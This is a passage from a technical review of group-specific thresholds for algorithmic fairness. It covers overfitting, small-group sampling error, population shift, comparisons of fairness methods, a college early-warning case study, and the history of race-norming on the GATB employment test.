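The forests also did worst under equalized odds, where memorisation completely hides the gap. The table shows the largest difference between groups in either error rate, before and after Narla fitted thresholds on the training records.

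| Data | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.701 → 0.654 | 1.000 → 0.659 | 0.686 → 0.731 |
| Census income | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.767 → 0.417 | 0.732 → 0.836 |
| Law school | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.518 → 0.016 | 0.524 → 0.472 |
| Health survey | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.056 → 0.039 | 0.053 → 0.071 |
| Pupils | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.314 → 0.114 | 0.263 → 0.180 |

The thresholds narrowed the gap for all ten other models but widened it for three of the five forests. On the law school data, they nearly closed the gaps of the other two models but barely reduced the forest's. Memorisation doesn't always make the thresholds ineffective, since on the same data the forest's gap in selection rates under demographic parity fell from 0.336 to 0.012.

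The three near-fair cases that got worse are weaker evidence than they seem. In one, the gap for consumer loans rose from 0.018 to 0.019, well within chance. The other two were agricultural loans, where the models Narla compared differed in more than the use of group-specific thresholds. The original models used a cut-off of 1/2, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer outcome extra weight. As a result, the share of businesses that gradient boosting predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. Its gap between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031, but the ratio between the rates for partnerships and corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04.

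On the consumer loans, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before the correction and for about 40% in every income band afterwards, twice the true rate. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of the fairness constraint from that of maximising balanced accuracy would need a version without the constraint. Narla also points out that two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which version is kept. The only health data come from a single survey panel.

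### Constraints on memorised records

The same problem affects methods that retrain the model. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced *OxonFair*, a toolkit that fits one threshold per group on held-out data. To show why the choice of data matters, they trained three models with default settings until each classified its training records perfectly. They then compared their toolkit with Fairlearn's "reductions" method, with both aiming for equal TPRs. The reductions method retrains a model repeatedly, changing how much each record's mistakes count until the groups match.

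| Model and data | TPR gap on test data, reductions | TPR gap on test data, OxonFair | Test accuracy, reductions | Test accuracy, OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census income | 8.8 points | 1.1 points | 81% | 81% |
| Random forest, census income | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | 86% | 86% |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 11.8 points | 2.9 points | 89% | 87% |

With reductions, the gap on the training records was 0 for all three models, so the method had nothing to change. The comparison varies the method as well as the data, so it isolates the effect of held-out records less cleanly than Narla's check. The heart attack data are also partly artificial, because the team removed half of the men without complications to create a disparity.

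Delaney and colleagues note that models for tabular data need not overfit. In another experiment, they required every final subset of a tree to contain at least 20 people, and the error rates on training, validation and test data were similar. A user who has to fit thresholds on the training records can therefore reduce the damage by restricting how closely the model fits those records.

That option is rarely available for image networks, but thresholds fitted on held-out data work on them. In a test on CelebA, thresholds were fitted to a ResNet-50, and a second output of the network estimated each person's sex. For labels that depend on sex, the thresholds reduced the gap in true positive rate between the sexes from 26.4 percentage points to 3.9 on test pictures, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. The best of three training methods left a gap of 6.5 points.

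### How many held-out records a threshold needs

The penalties in the chest X-ray experiment failed even with held-out images, because a network with millions of weights can overfit those too. A threshold is much less able to overfit. With 182 positive records in a group, moving a threshold can produce at most 183 different sets of decisions about them, while a network that can memorise any labels can produce all 2^182, or about 6 × 10^54.

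What remains is ordinary sampling error. If a group's true TPR at some cut-off is p, and the held-out data contain n truly positive people from that group, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The n in the formula is the number of truly positive people in the group, which can be a small share of the data. The CelebA validation set contains 19,867 photographs, but only 182 show blond men, according to *ExMap* (2024). At a TPR of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/182), or 3.7 points, so a threshold that gives a TPR of exactly 50% on these photographs will usually give between 43% and 57% on new ones.

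| Truly positive people in the group | Standard error at a TPR of 50% | Standard error at a TPR of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 12.6 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 182 | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |

A standard error of 1 point would require 2,500 blond men. A validation set with the same proportions would need about 273,000 photographs to include that many, which is more than the whole of CelebA. The standard error for the 2,874 blond women in the validation set is below 1 point, so nearly all the uncertainty about the gap comes from the men.

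The formula is for a cut-off fixed in advance, but a program picks the cut-off from the data. This widens the margin of error only a little. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, there is a 95% chance that the estimated TPR is within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the true one at every cut-off at once. For 182 men this margin is 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for a single cut-off chosen in advance.

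The test set adds further error. It contains 180 blond men, so even if the fitted thresholds gave equal TPRs on the validation pictures, the test gap would typically be about 5 points (√2 × 3.7) in either direction.

The formula also gives a rough rule for when to correct a gap. The gap that remains after correction is typically about one standard error, so the correction helps only if the original gap was larger than that. The gap on CelebA, at more than 40 points, is far larger. If two groups differ by 1 point and the standard error is 4, fitting separate thresholds is more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it. This is a second reason to expect Narla's pattern, in which thresholds helped where the gap was large and did harm where it was small.

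Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, measured how well group thresholds carry over to new pictures. Their method, conformal prediction, uses a threshold to choose a set of possible labels for each picture, so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. On Waterbirds, with one shared threshold, the sets contained the true label for 89% of pictures overall but only 51% of pictures of waterbirds on land. With a separate threshold for each group, the worst group averaged between 85.6% and 88.4% across eight combinations of network and dataset, even though the two smallest groups in Waterbirds each made up 2.5% of the data used for fitting.

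Average coverage over the groups was 90.2%, almost exactly the target. Octadion and colleagues show that the worst group's remaining shortfall is about what chance would produce, since the lowest of four noisy figures tends to be below their average. Any worst-group figure has this bias, which grows with the number of groups. Changing the training method shifted worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold and at most 2.4 points with group thresholds.

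More complicated corrections need more data. Putzel (2022) extended post-processing to outcomes with three or more classes. For each group and each pair of classes, the method fits the probability of changing a prediction from one class to the other. It removed the whole disparity in all four datasets on the records used for fitting, but only in the largest dataset on new records.

| Dataset | Records | Fitted probabilities | Disparity before | Disparity on new records | Accuracy before | Accuracy on new records |
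|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 88% | 83% |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 93% | 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 74% | 61% |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 78% | 41% |

The obesity data provide only 30 records for each fitted probability. These models had not necessarily memorised anything, so the failures show that a correction with only a few dozen numbers can itself overfit.

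Delaney and colleagues found a similar limit in text. They fitted thresholds for detecting hate speech on Twitter and required a TPR gap between men and women of less than 5 points on the validation messages. On test messages, the gap was 8.5 points when they maximised accuracy, 2.1 when they maximised the F1 score and 7.3 when they maximised balanced accuracy. Using people's recorded sex instead of estimating it from the text did not reliably improve the results, so they attribute this limit to the small number of positive examples.

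With a random forest, a program can fit thresholds on the whole training set without using memorised scores, because each person's out-of-bag score comes only from trees trained without that person's record. However, Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that the error estimated from these scores can overstate the true error, most of all when classes are balanced, records are few and predictors are many. For other models, cross-validation does a similar job by training several copies, each without a different part of the data. AIF360, an alternative to Fairlearn, uses cross-validation for its group thresholds.

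### Groups with fewer than 30 records

Four of the five high-disparity failures in Narla's count are unrelated to memorisation. The disparity measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates, however small the groups. The COMPAS test set of 1,235 people includes seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The Native American selection rate must therefore be either 0% or 100%, and changing one Asian defendant's rating moves that group's rate by 14 percentage points. Several of the reported COMPAS gaps, 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571, equal six, five and four sevenths to three decimal places.

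Narla recalculated the gaps after excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed only 8 of the 1,235 people in COMPAS and 30 of the 20,000 in the census data. Without those groups, thresholds still fitted on training records narrowed the gap for all six models.

| Data and model | Before, all groups | After, all groups | Before, groups of 30 or more | After, groups of 30 or more |
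|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 | 0.714 | 0.202 | 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.361 | 0.200 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.301 | 0.114 |
| Census, random forest | 0.290 | 0.193 | 0.276 | 0.177 |
| Census, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.302 | 0.078 |

This raises the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14, and the one remaining failure, the pupils' forest, succeeds when its thresholds are fitted on held-out data. However, the filter changes only what Narla measures. The seven Asian defendants still get decisions from a threshold based on very few people, and seven cases are too few to show whether it treats them fairly.

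Thirty records is also a low minimum. A selection rate based on 30 people has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. A TPR is estimated only from the people who are truly positive, so if 20% of a group of 30 are positive, the estimate is based on six people and has a standard error of up to 20 points. In very small samples, the method may not run. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) reports that post-processing for equalized odds needs predictions of both classes in every group, and that some small datasets did not have them.

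### When the population changes

Thresholds fitted to one population can become outdated when the population changes. Thresholds for demographic parity are more fragile than those for equalized odds, because a change in base rates alone can break demographic parity but not equalized odds. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a useful classifier with fixed thresholds can meet demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the groups' base rates move in one particular proportion to each other.

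The same paper shows how to refit the thresholds without waiting for new outcomes. The TPR and FPR at each cut-off stay the same under this kind of change, so a change in the approval rate reveals the new base rate:

new base rate = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the loan example, B's cut-off of 0.4 has a TPR of 73.8%, an FPR of 25.8% and an approval rate of 45%. If the approval rate rises to 55%, the base rate must have risen from 40% to about 61%. The lender can then update B's scores, treating an old score of 0.5 as a 70% chance of repayment, and choose new cut-offs. The method gives wrong answers if the relationship between the features and the outcome has also changed, as it probably had between the Stanford and Boston X-rays.

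Thresholds seem to transfer better over time than between places, at least when predicting income. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that thresholds chosen to equalise selection rates by race in one US state could fail to do so in another. Thresholds fitted on national data from 2014 still gave equal selection rates in 2018, although accuracy fell. Four years is a short period, and a stable labour market may explain the result.

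Medical data over a longer period are less reassuring. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained random forests on 2013 surgery records from US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance through 2023. The data covered over 1.7 million operations. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, with one threshold for all patients. The gap in accuracy between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Recalibrating the models whenever their overall calibration slipped returned the gap to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and had no effect on it for pneumonia.

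The study used shared thresholds, so it does not show how group thresholds would have performed over time. Group thresholds also face an extra risk. Recalibration changes the scores, so an unchanged cut-off then selects different people. Anyone who recalibrates a model also has to refit its thresholds.

Narla recommends continuous monitoring and tested one method, a cumulative sum. At each check, the program adds up how far the gap in selection rates exceeds 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 would trigger it at the third check. Of the 21 corrected models, 9 set off the alarm within two steps because the thresholds had never brought their gap below 0.1. Another 5 set it off seven or eight steps after Narla began to widen their gaps artificially. Narla did not test the method on a real change in a population, so the test shows only that the alarm works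 as designed.

A lender can monitor selection rates as soon as it makes decisions, but monitoring TPRs requires true outcomes, which accumulate slowly for small groups. In their comparison by race, Davis and colleagues included only Black and white patients because the other groups were too small to divide by quarter. Their data from 2014 onwards include 11,396 operations on Native American patients. At the average death rate of 1%, there would be about three deaths per quarter, and a TPR of 80% estimated from three patients has a standard error of 23 percentage points.

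## Census income data and the comparison with other fairness methods

Cruz and Hardt compared fairness methods by training 11,000 models, most of them on American census data. Group thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method they could run. Many researchers have treated these thresholds, which are quick to compute, as a simple baseline to improve on. The result also conflicts with the view in a review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it pursues both during training.

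### Why thresholds had looked worse

Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons. The first was to compare methods that enforce fairness to different degrees. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods shrink the gap between groups without closing it. Researchers usually set thresholds to close the gap completely, because a simple search can find such thresholds and popular software offered no looser option.

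Requiring exactly equal TPR and FPR across groups can reduce accuracy far more than allowing a small gap. In a worked example from their conference talk, Cruz and Hardt measure this gap as the largest difference in either rate between any two groups.

| Thresholds | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for accuracy alone | 0.44 | 80.1% |
| Gap of at most 0.05 | 0.05 | 79.9% |
| Exact equality | 0 | 77.6% |

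Suppose an in-processing method reaches 79% accuracy with a gap of 0.05. It is 1.4 percentage points more accurate than exact thresholds, but 0.9 points less accurate than thresholds with the same gap.

The second error is to compare methods whose underlying models differ in quality. If a team builds its fairness method on gradient boosting and compares it with thresholds on a weaker model, gradient boosting's better scores may explain the whole difference. The same can happen within one model family, because some fairness methods use at least ten times as much computing time as ordinary training.

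Delaney and colleagues also note that most fairness methods do not optimise balanced accuracy, so they do badly in a comparison that uses it. Moving these methods' thresholds afterwards to raise balanced accuracy makes the groups less equal again. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing thresholds for the performance objective and the fairness criterion together.

### Unprocessing

To put different methods on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt reverse the usual correction. Post-processing looks for the most accurate group thresholds that keep the gap within a limit. Unprocessing drops the limit and looks for the most accurate group thresholds, whatever the gap. Applied to a model trained for fairness, it gives the best unconstrained classifier that the model's scores allow. The full procedure has five steps:

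1. Train all the models, with and without fairness methods, on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess each model on a validation set with another 20% of the records.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Fit group thresholds to that model's scores on the validation set, once for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
5. On the remaining 20%, compare the results with all the original models.

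In an invented example, model A is trained normally and has an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 0.40. Model B is trained with a fairness constraint and has an accuracy of 79% and a gap of 0.10, so neither model is better on both measures. Unprocessing raises B's accuracy to 80% and its gap to 0.36. A is still one point more accurate, which means its scores are better. If A remains more accurate at every permitted gap, thresholds that limit its gap to 0.10 will make it at least as accurate as B. The last step checks this on new records, because the theory guarantees it only when the scores are close to the true probabilities.

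Unprocessing hardly changes models trained without a fairness method, because their scores are roughly calibrated within groups and the most accurate threshold for calibrated scores is 1/2 in every group. It changes models trained for fairness a great deal. On the income data, it gave them high accuracy and large gaps between groups, similar to those of the ordinary models, which suggests that both sets of scores contained much the same information.

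### Twenty methods on census records

The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with race as the sensitive trait and four groups: white, Black, Asian and other. Cruz and Hardt trained four kinds of model: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with five fairness methods:

- **Correlation remover**, a pre-processing method that removes the correlation between the features and the sensitive trait.
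- **Learned fair representations**, a pre-processing method that replaces the features with new ones meant to hide the group.
- **Exponentiated gradient** and **grid search**, two in-processing versions of Fairlearn's reductions method.
- **FairGBM**, a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints.

Cruz and Hardt tested 16 combinations of fairness method and model, because some methods work with only some models, plus the four ordinary models. They trained each of these 20 options 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which made 1,000 models per task.

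| Task | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary gradient boosting | 82.1% |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary gradient boosting | 80.8% |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 71.3% |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search | 77.0% |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 83.1% |

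On all five tasks, thresholds on the model in the table matched or beat each of the 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Of the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM came closest. Learned fair representations could make the gap small, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

On three of the five tasks, a model trained with a fairness method got the best scores. This is consistent with the main result, but it means fairness methods can still be useful for improving scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain some of the gain. They also cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from data with wrong labels.

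Solving for the thresholds was also much faster, usually taking a few seconds, while exponentiated gradient and grid search took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary gradient boosting. Models trained for fairness also ended up with widely varying gaps, whereas thresholds let the user choose the gap directly.

Cruz and Hardt repeated the experiment with only white and Black people, and also ran it on the MEPS health survey. The result held in all eleven scenarios, but these are not fully independent, because ten of them use the same five census tasks and all of them use race. The income model's gap before correction was 0.16 with two groups, compared with 0.38 with four. The two-group gaps for change of address and employment were below 0.01, so there was almost nothing for any method to correct.

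### Conditions that favoured thresholds

The census tasks suit thresholds well. Gradient boosting is hard to outperform on tabular data like this, so its scores are probably close to the best possible. The validation sets contain between 120,000 and 460,000 people, so sampling error in the thresholds is small. The health survey has only 49,075 people in total, and its confidence intervals were the widest. Cruz and Hardt think that scores may be further from the optimum on small datasets like this.

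They also fitted the thresholds on validation records, which protected the thresholds from overfitting. Exponentiated gradient and grid search instead enforce fairness on the training records, which fails for error rates when a model has memorised those records. Because the 1,000 models had random settings, some may have overfitted badly and others hardly at all, and the comparison does not separate them. Part of the thresholds' advantage could therefore come from using held-out data, as in Delaney and colleagues' tests of decision trees and random forests.

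Holding out records for post-processing also leaves fewer for training the model. Xian and Zhao allowed for this by letting in-processing methods train on the records that post-processing methods had set aside. The extra training data could favour in-processing when a dataset has only a few thousand records, but would make little difference with a million.

Thresholds also require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which Fairlearn's reductions method does not. The census result does not show that thresholds would still do better where a lender or employer cannot use race. Xian and Zhao tested both kinds of method under this restriction by training a second model to predict the group.

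Thresholds do not outperform other methods on every measure, even when the group is known. Delaney and colleagues compared their toolkit with the reductions method on an older set of census income records. They used both to seek demographic parity between racial groups, and varied the number of groups by merging small ones. They applied the thresholds to a gradient boosting model, and the times below exclude the 0.6 seconds it took to train.

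| Groups | Accuracy, reductions | Accuracy, thresholds | Gap, reductions | Gap, thresholds | Time, reductions | Time, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 20.0 s | 0.04 s |
| 3 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points | 25.0 s | 0.07 s |
| 4 | 86.7% | 86.8% | 1.6 points | 1.2 points | 28.4 s | 0.79 s |
| 5 | 86.5% | 86.9% | 3.8 points | 1.9 points | 47.0 s | 42.9 s |

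The thresholds were at least as accurate each time, but left a larger gap with two or three groups. Their speed advantage almost disappeared with five groups, because the toolkit tries combinations of thresholds across all groups. Cruz and Hardt's linear programme avoids this search, but cannot optimise measures such as the F1 score.

### Can another method do better than thresholds?

Cruz and Hardt's results form a Pareto frontier, a curve showing the highest accuracy reached at each gap size. Other researchers have treated such curves as the limit of what any method can achieve with a given model. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, argue that frontiers based on post-processing are too low and that several methods do better.

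The paper's own method combines last-layer retraining with group thresholds by giving each group its own constant in the logit.

They compared it with three kinds of correction on COMPAS, census income and the "attractive" label in CelebA. The gap here is the sum of the differences in TPR and FPR, in percentage points. The results are averages over three runs.

| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap | Income: accuracy | Gap | CelebA: accuracy | Gap |
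|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.6% | 38.9 | 85.2% | 20.7 | 82.7% | 26.4 |
| Randomly changed decisions (Hardt et al.) | 62.3% | 9.9 | 82.1% | 10.8 | 79.6% | 11.8 |
| Group thresholds (Jang et al.) | 63.6% | 2.2 | 82.1% | 3.0 | 80.8% | 5.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 63.7% | 3.3 | 83.2% | 5.4 | 81.2% | 4.8 |
| Chai and colleagues | 63.9% | 1.0 | 83.5% | 3.1 | 81.5% | 3.0 |

Randomly changing yes/no decisions did worst, as expected, because this version of post-processing ignores the scores. The new method was 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate than group thresholds, but accuracy varied by about as much between runs, so the gains are uncertain. The clearest improvement is on CelebA, where the gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.0.

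This does not refute the census result, because Cruz and Hardt advise choosing the best model of any kind and then setting thresholds, while Chai and colleagues hold the type of network fixed and ask how much fairness it allows. Retraining the last layer may help a team that must use one particular network, but a team that can choose its model may gain more from a better one.

Chai and colleagues also propose a higher frontier. For each permitted gap, they look for the TPRs and FPRs that give the highest accuracy under two conditions. Overall accuracy cannot exceed that of ordinary training, and accuracy within each group cannot exceed that of the better of two models, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone. The resulting curve for equalized odds is almost flat, and they conclude that equal error rates need not reduce accuracy.

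This conclusion is too strong, because the two conditions do not ensure that any model can reach the chosen rates. Suppose 10% of a group is positive and the model has no useful information about its members, so it rejects everyone and is right 90% of the time. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would have the same accuracy, so the method treats these rates as possible, even though no classifier could reach them with the information available. The new frontier is an upper bound that may be far too high, whereas thresholds give a level that a real classifier has reached.

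Their analysis of meeting two criteria at once is more solid. Under equalized odds, the difference between two groups' approval rates equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the loan example, this is 0.2 × (0.739 − 0.261), or 9.6 percentage points. To reach demographic parity as well, the lender would need TPR = FPR, so it would have to approve good and bad payers at the same rate. It could then be no more accurate than if it gave everybody the same answer.

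### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, and later studies seem to disagree about images. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on three image datasets, using five fairness measures and two accuracy measures. Pre-processing did best, and both pre-processing and in-processing clearly outperformed post-processing.

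Yang, Jiang and colleagues did not test group thresholds. They chose only methods designed for images, and they list the method of Hardt and colleagues as one for tabular data. Some of the post-processing methods they describe for images alter the picture before the network processes it. Their ranking is therefore little evidence about group thresholds, although readers could easily take it as evidence against them. They also found that results varied greatly between datasets, and warn against generalising from any single one.

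Studies that tested thresholds on images are more favourable to them. In the CelebA experiment by Delaney and colleagues, thresholds left a smaller TPR gap than any of the three training methods. They also cite a benchmark of medical images by Zong and colleagues, in which the leading in-processing methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. But other methods can improve on thresholds alone for overfit networks. Veldanda and colleagues got lower error at the same permitted gap by adding MinDiff and early stopping before setting thresholds, and Chai and colleagues got a smaller gap by retraining the last layer.

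Text data has received less attention. Xian and Zhao's comparison included a demanding test in which the language model BERT reads short biographies and predicts each person's occupation from 28 options, with gender as the sensitive trait. They calibrated the model's scores on held-out records before post-processing, a step the census models hardly needed.

### Corrections that helped the wrong group

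Many organisations buy a model that they cannot retrain, so post-processing is one of their few options. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation at a public college in Ontario. The college uses an early warning system to predict which new students will not complete their programme, so that advisers can offer them help. A vendor's platform chose the model, and college staff can see little of how it works.

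The team could not run experiments on the college's own system, so they used gradient boosting to build a replica from the records of 168,550 students. They tried six published corrections without altering the replica and measured the results on 42,138 held-out students. A positive decision predicts that a student will succeed and keeps that student off the advisers' list, so a false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts.

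Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. The table gives the results for three of the six corrections.

| Correction | Predicted to succeed, domestic | Predicted to succeed, international | FPR, domestic | FPR, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
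| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group thresholds, 50% target | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The reject option changes uncertain predictions in favour of a disadvantaged group. Bias mitigation estimates how a prediction would differ if the student belonged to the other group, and corrects some predictions in the disadvantaged group. The team's versions of both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group but already had the higher rate of predicted success, so both methods widened the gap from 16 points to about 20.

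Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The reported rates imply that about 580 of these students did not succeed, and the mitigation removed them from the list of people advisers would contact.

When McConvey and colleagues instead defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower rate of predicted success, the reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. It also raised the FPR for domestic students from 43.8% to 49.9%, so advisers would miss more of those who were struggling. Bias mitigation changed no predictions under the new definition.

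Neither definition determines which students need help. The rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded, so much of the gap in predictions reflects a gap in recorded outcomes. McConvey and colleagues cannot tell whether that gap comes from admissions, support or bias in the records. The model was already more likely to miss a struggling international student than a struggling domestic one, so predicting success for more international students was the wrong remedy for those who were struggling.

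The group thresholds failed for a different reason. The team set them so that about half of each group would be predicted to succeed, which put roughly half of all students on the list. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. The team chose the 50% target, and the method would work with another. The replica predicted success for 82% of students overall, so a target of 82% would have equalised the groups and kept the list at its original length.

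The other three corrections either changed little or made things worse. Modification with bias scores nearly closed the TPR gap between women and men by predicting success for almost everybody. The FPR rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the fairness measure improves while advisers overlook more of the students who need them.

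Cruz and Hardt recommend choosing thresholds from measured error rates, which requires no guess about which group is disadvantaged. None of the six corrections used this method, so the study is stronger evidence against particular implementations than against group thresholds. The replica's error rates may also differ from those of the college's own system, and the outcome labels count a student who transfers to another college as a failure.

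## Employment tests and decisions that may not use the group

To apply group thresholds, a decision maker must know each person's group when making the decision. American law forbids employers to use race or sex in this way when hiring. The ban was a response to a government testing programme that had, in effect, set separate cut-offs for different groups.

### Ranking applicants within their own group

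State job offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test of reasoning, perception and dexterity, to decide which applicants to refer to employers. Around 1980, the U.S. Employment Service, which advised those offices, wanted employers to rely on the test more. On average, black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Employers who hired the top scorers would have hired few black or Hispanic applicants and risked being sued.

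The Service therefore reported each score as a percentile rank within the applicant's own group, which was black, Hispanic or "other" (mostly white and Asian). According to Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a raw score of 300 in one family of skilled jobs put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

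A single cut-off on these percentiles is equivalent to a separate raw-score cut-off for each group. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 review, gives an example from another job family, where the 70th percentile was a raw score of 283 for black applicants and 327 for white ones. An office that referred everyone at or above the 70th percentile was applying those two raw-score cut-offs. Every percentile cut-off had a corresponding pair of raw-score cut-offs, because the conversion kept applicants in the same order within each group.

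The aim was demographic parity, since the same share of each group scores above any given within-group percentile. But the Service had computed the percentiles from people already working, whose scores differed from those of applicants. It also measured the gap between groups with all jobs pooled. The review illustrates the pooling error with two invented jobs. In each job, minority applicants average 6 points below the majority, but the pooled gap is 7 because a larger share of minority applicants is in the lower-scoring job. Thresholds that fit one hospital's patients but not another's fail for much the same reason.

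### What the review concluded

When the Justice Department learned of the practice, it threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. Under a 1986 agreement, the Service stopped extending the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had examined it.

The committee estimated that GATB scores correlated at about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. When a test predicts performance this weakly, many capable people fail it, and more of them come from the lower-scoring group. The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters who had taken the test and whose supervisors had rated them. Gottfredson later simulated raising every black carpenter's score by about one standard deviation.

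| | White | Black | Black, scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 91 | 45 | 45 |
| Base rate (good workers) | 78% | 36% | 36% |
| TPR | 60 / 71 = 85% | 8 / 16 = 50% | 14 / 16 = 88% |
| FPR | 9 / 20 = 45% | 5 / 29 = 17% | 17 / 29 = 59% |
| PPV | 60 / 69 = 87% | 8 / 13 = 62% | 14 / 31 = 45% |

The test was unfair to black carpenters by TPR and unfair to white ones by PPV. ProPublica and Northpointe later had the same kind of conflict over COMPAS. The committee recognised that the two kinds of fairness can rarely both be satisfied, nearly three decades before Chouldechova's proof. Raising the scores lets six more good workers and twelve more poor ones pass.

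The committee compared two ways of raising scores. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores, within-group ranking in effect adds m to every minority score. The alternative, performance-based scoring, adds only enough to make the scores of equally good workers match. If the test has a correlation of r with performance and predicts equally well in both groups, a gap of m standard deviations on the test implies a gap of r × m in performance. Comparing people who perform equally well therefore removes r² × m of the test gap, and the adjustment is the remainder:

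(1 − r²) × m

With r = 0.3, the performance-based adjustment is 91% of the gap, so equal opportunity and demographic parity require almost the same cut-offs for a weak test. For a perfect test, the adjustment would be zero.

The next table shows the committee's estimates for a job where 20% of majority applicants are referred. The estimates come from 72 studies with below-average correlations. The second scenario assumes that the test predicts less well for minority workers and somewhat overstates their performance.

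| Rule | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants referred | Correlation, second scenario | Minority applicants referred, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group ranks | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based scores | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

The committee judged that using raw scores would do harm far out of proportion to the gain in performance, and recommended that the adjustments continue. It noted that the performance lost through adjustment would matter more to an employer with ten or twenty viable candidates for each opening. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score, so that no white applicant would lose a referral. It criticised the secrecy of the adjustments most sharply, because applicants did not know that percentiles for different groups came from different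 tables. It proposed telling employers which group a rank referred to and reporting each applicant's chance of performing above average. If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3, that chance is 38% for someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants and 62% for someone at the 84th.

Gottfredson and other critics replied that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding. Weak prediction harms low scorers of every race, but the adjustment raised the scores of all black and Hispanic applicants and of nobody else. Under top-down referral, it also helped the highest scorers among them first, who were not the people the test had wrongly rejected. The critics also thought the committee had underestimated the test's accuracy, which would make the adjustments too large. These are fair objections to the committee's argument from test error, but they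 do not refute its separate judgement that a weak test shouldn't add to the disadvantages of groups that had suffered discrimination.

### The ban of 1991

Congress banned score adjustments within two years. The committee's definition of fairness had appeared in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became known, the sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it would create quotas, accepted the ban.

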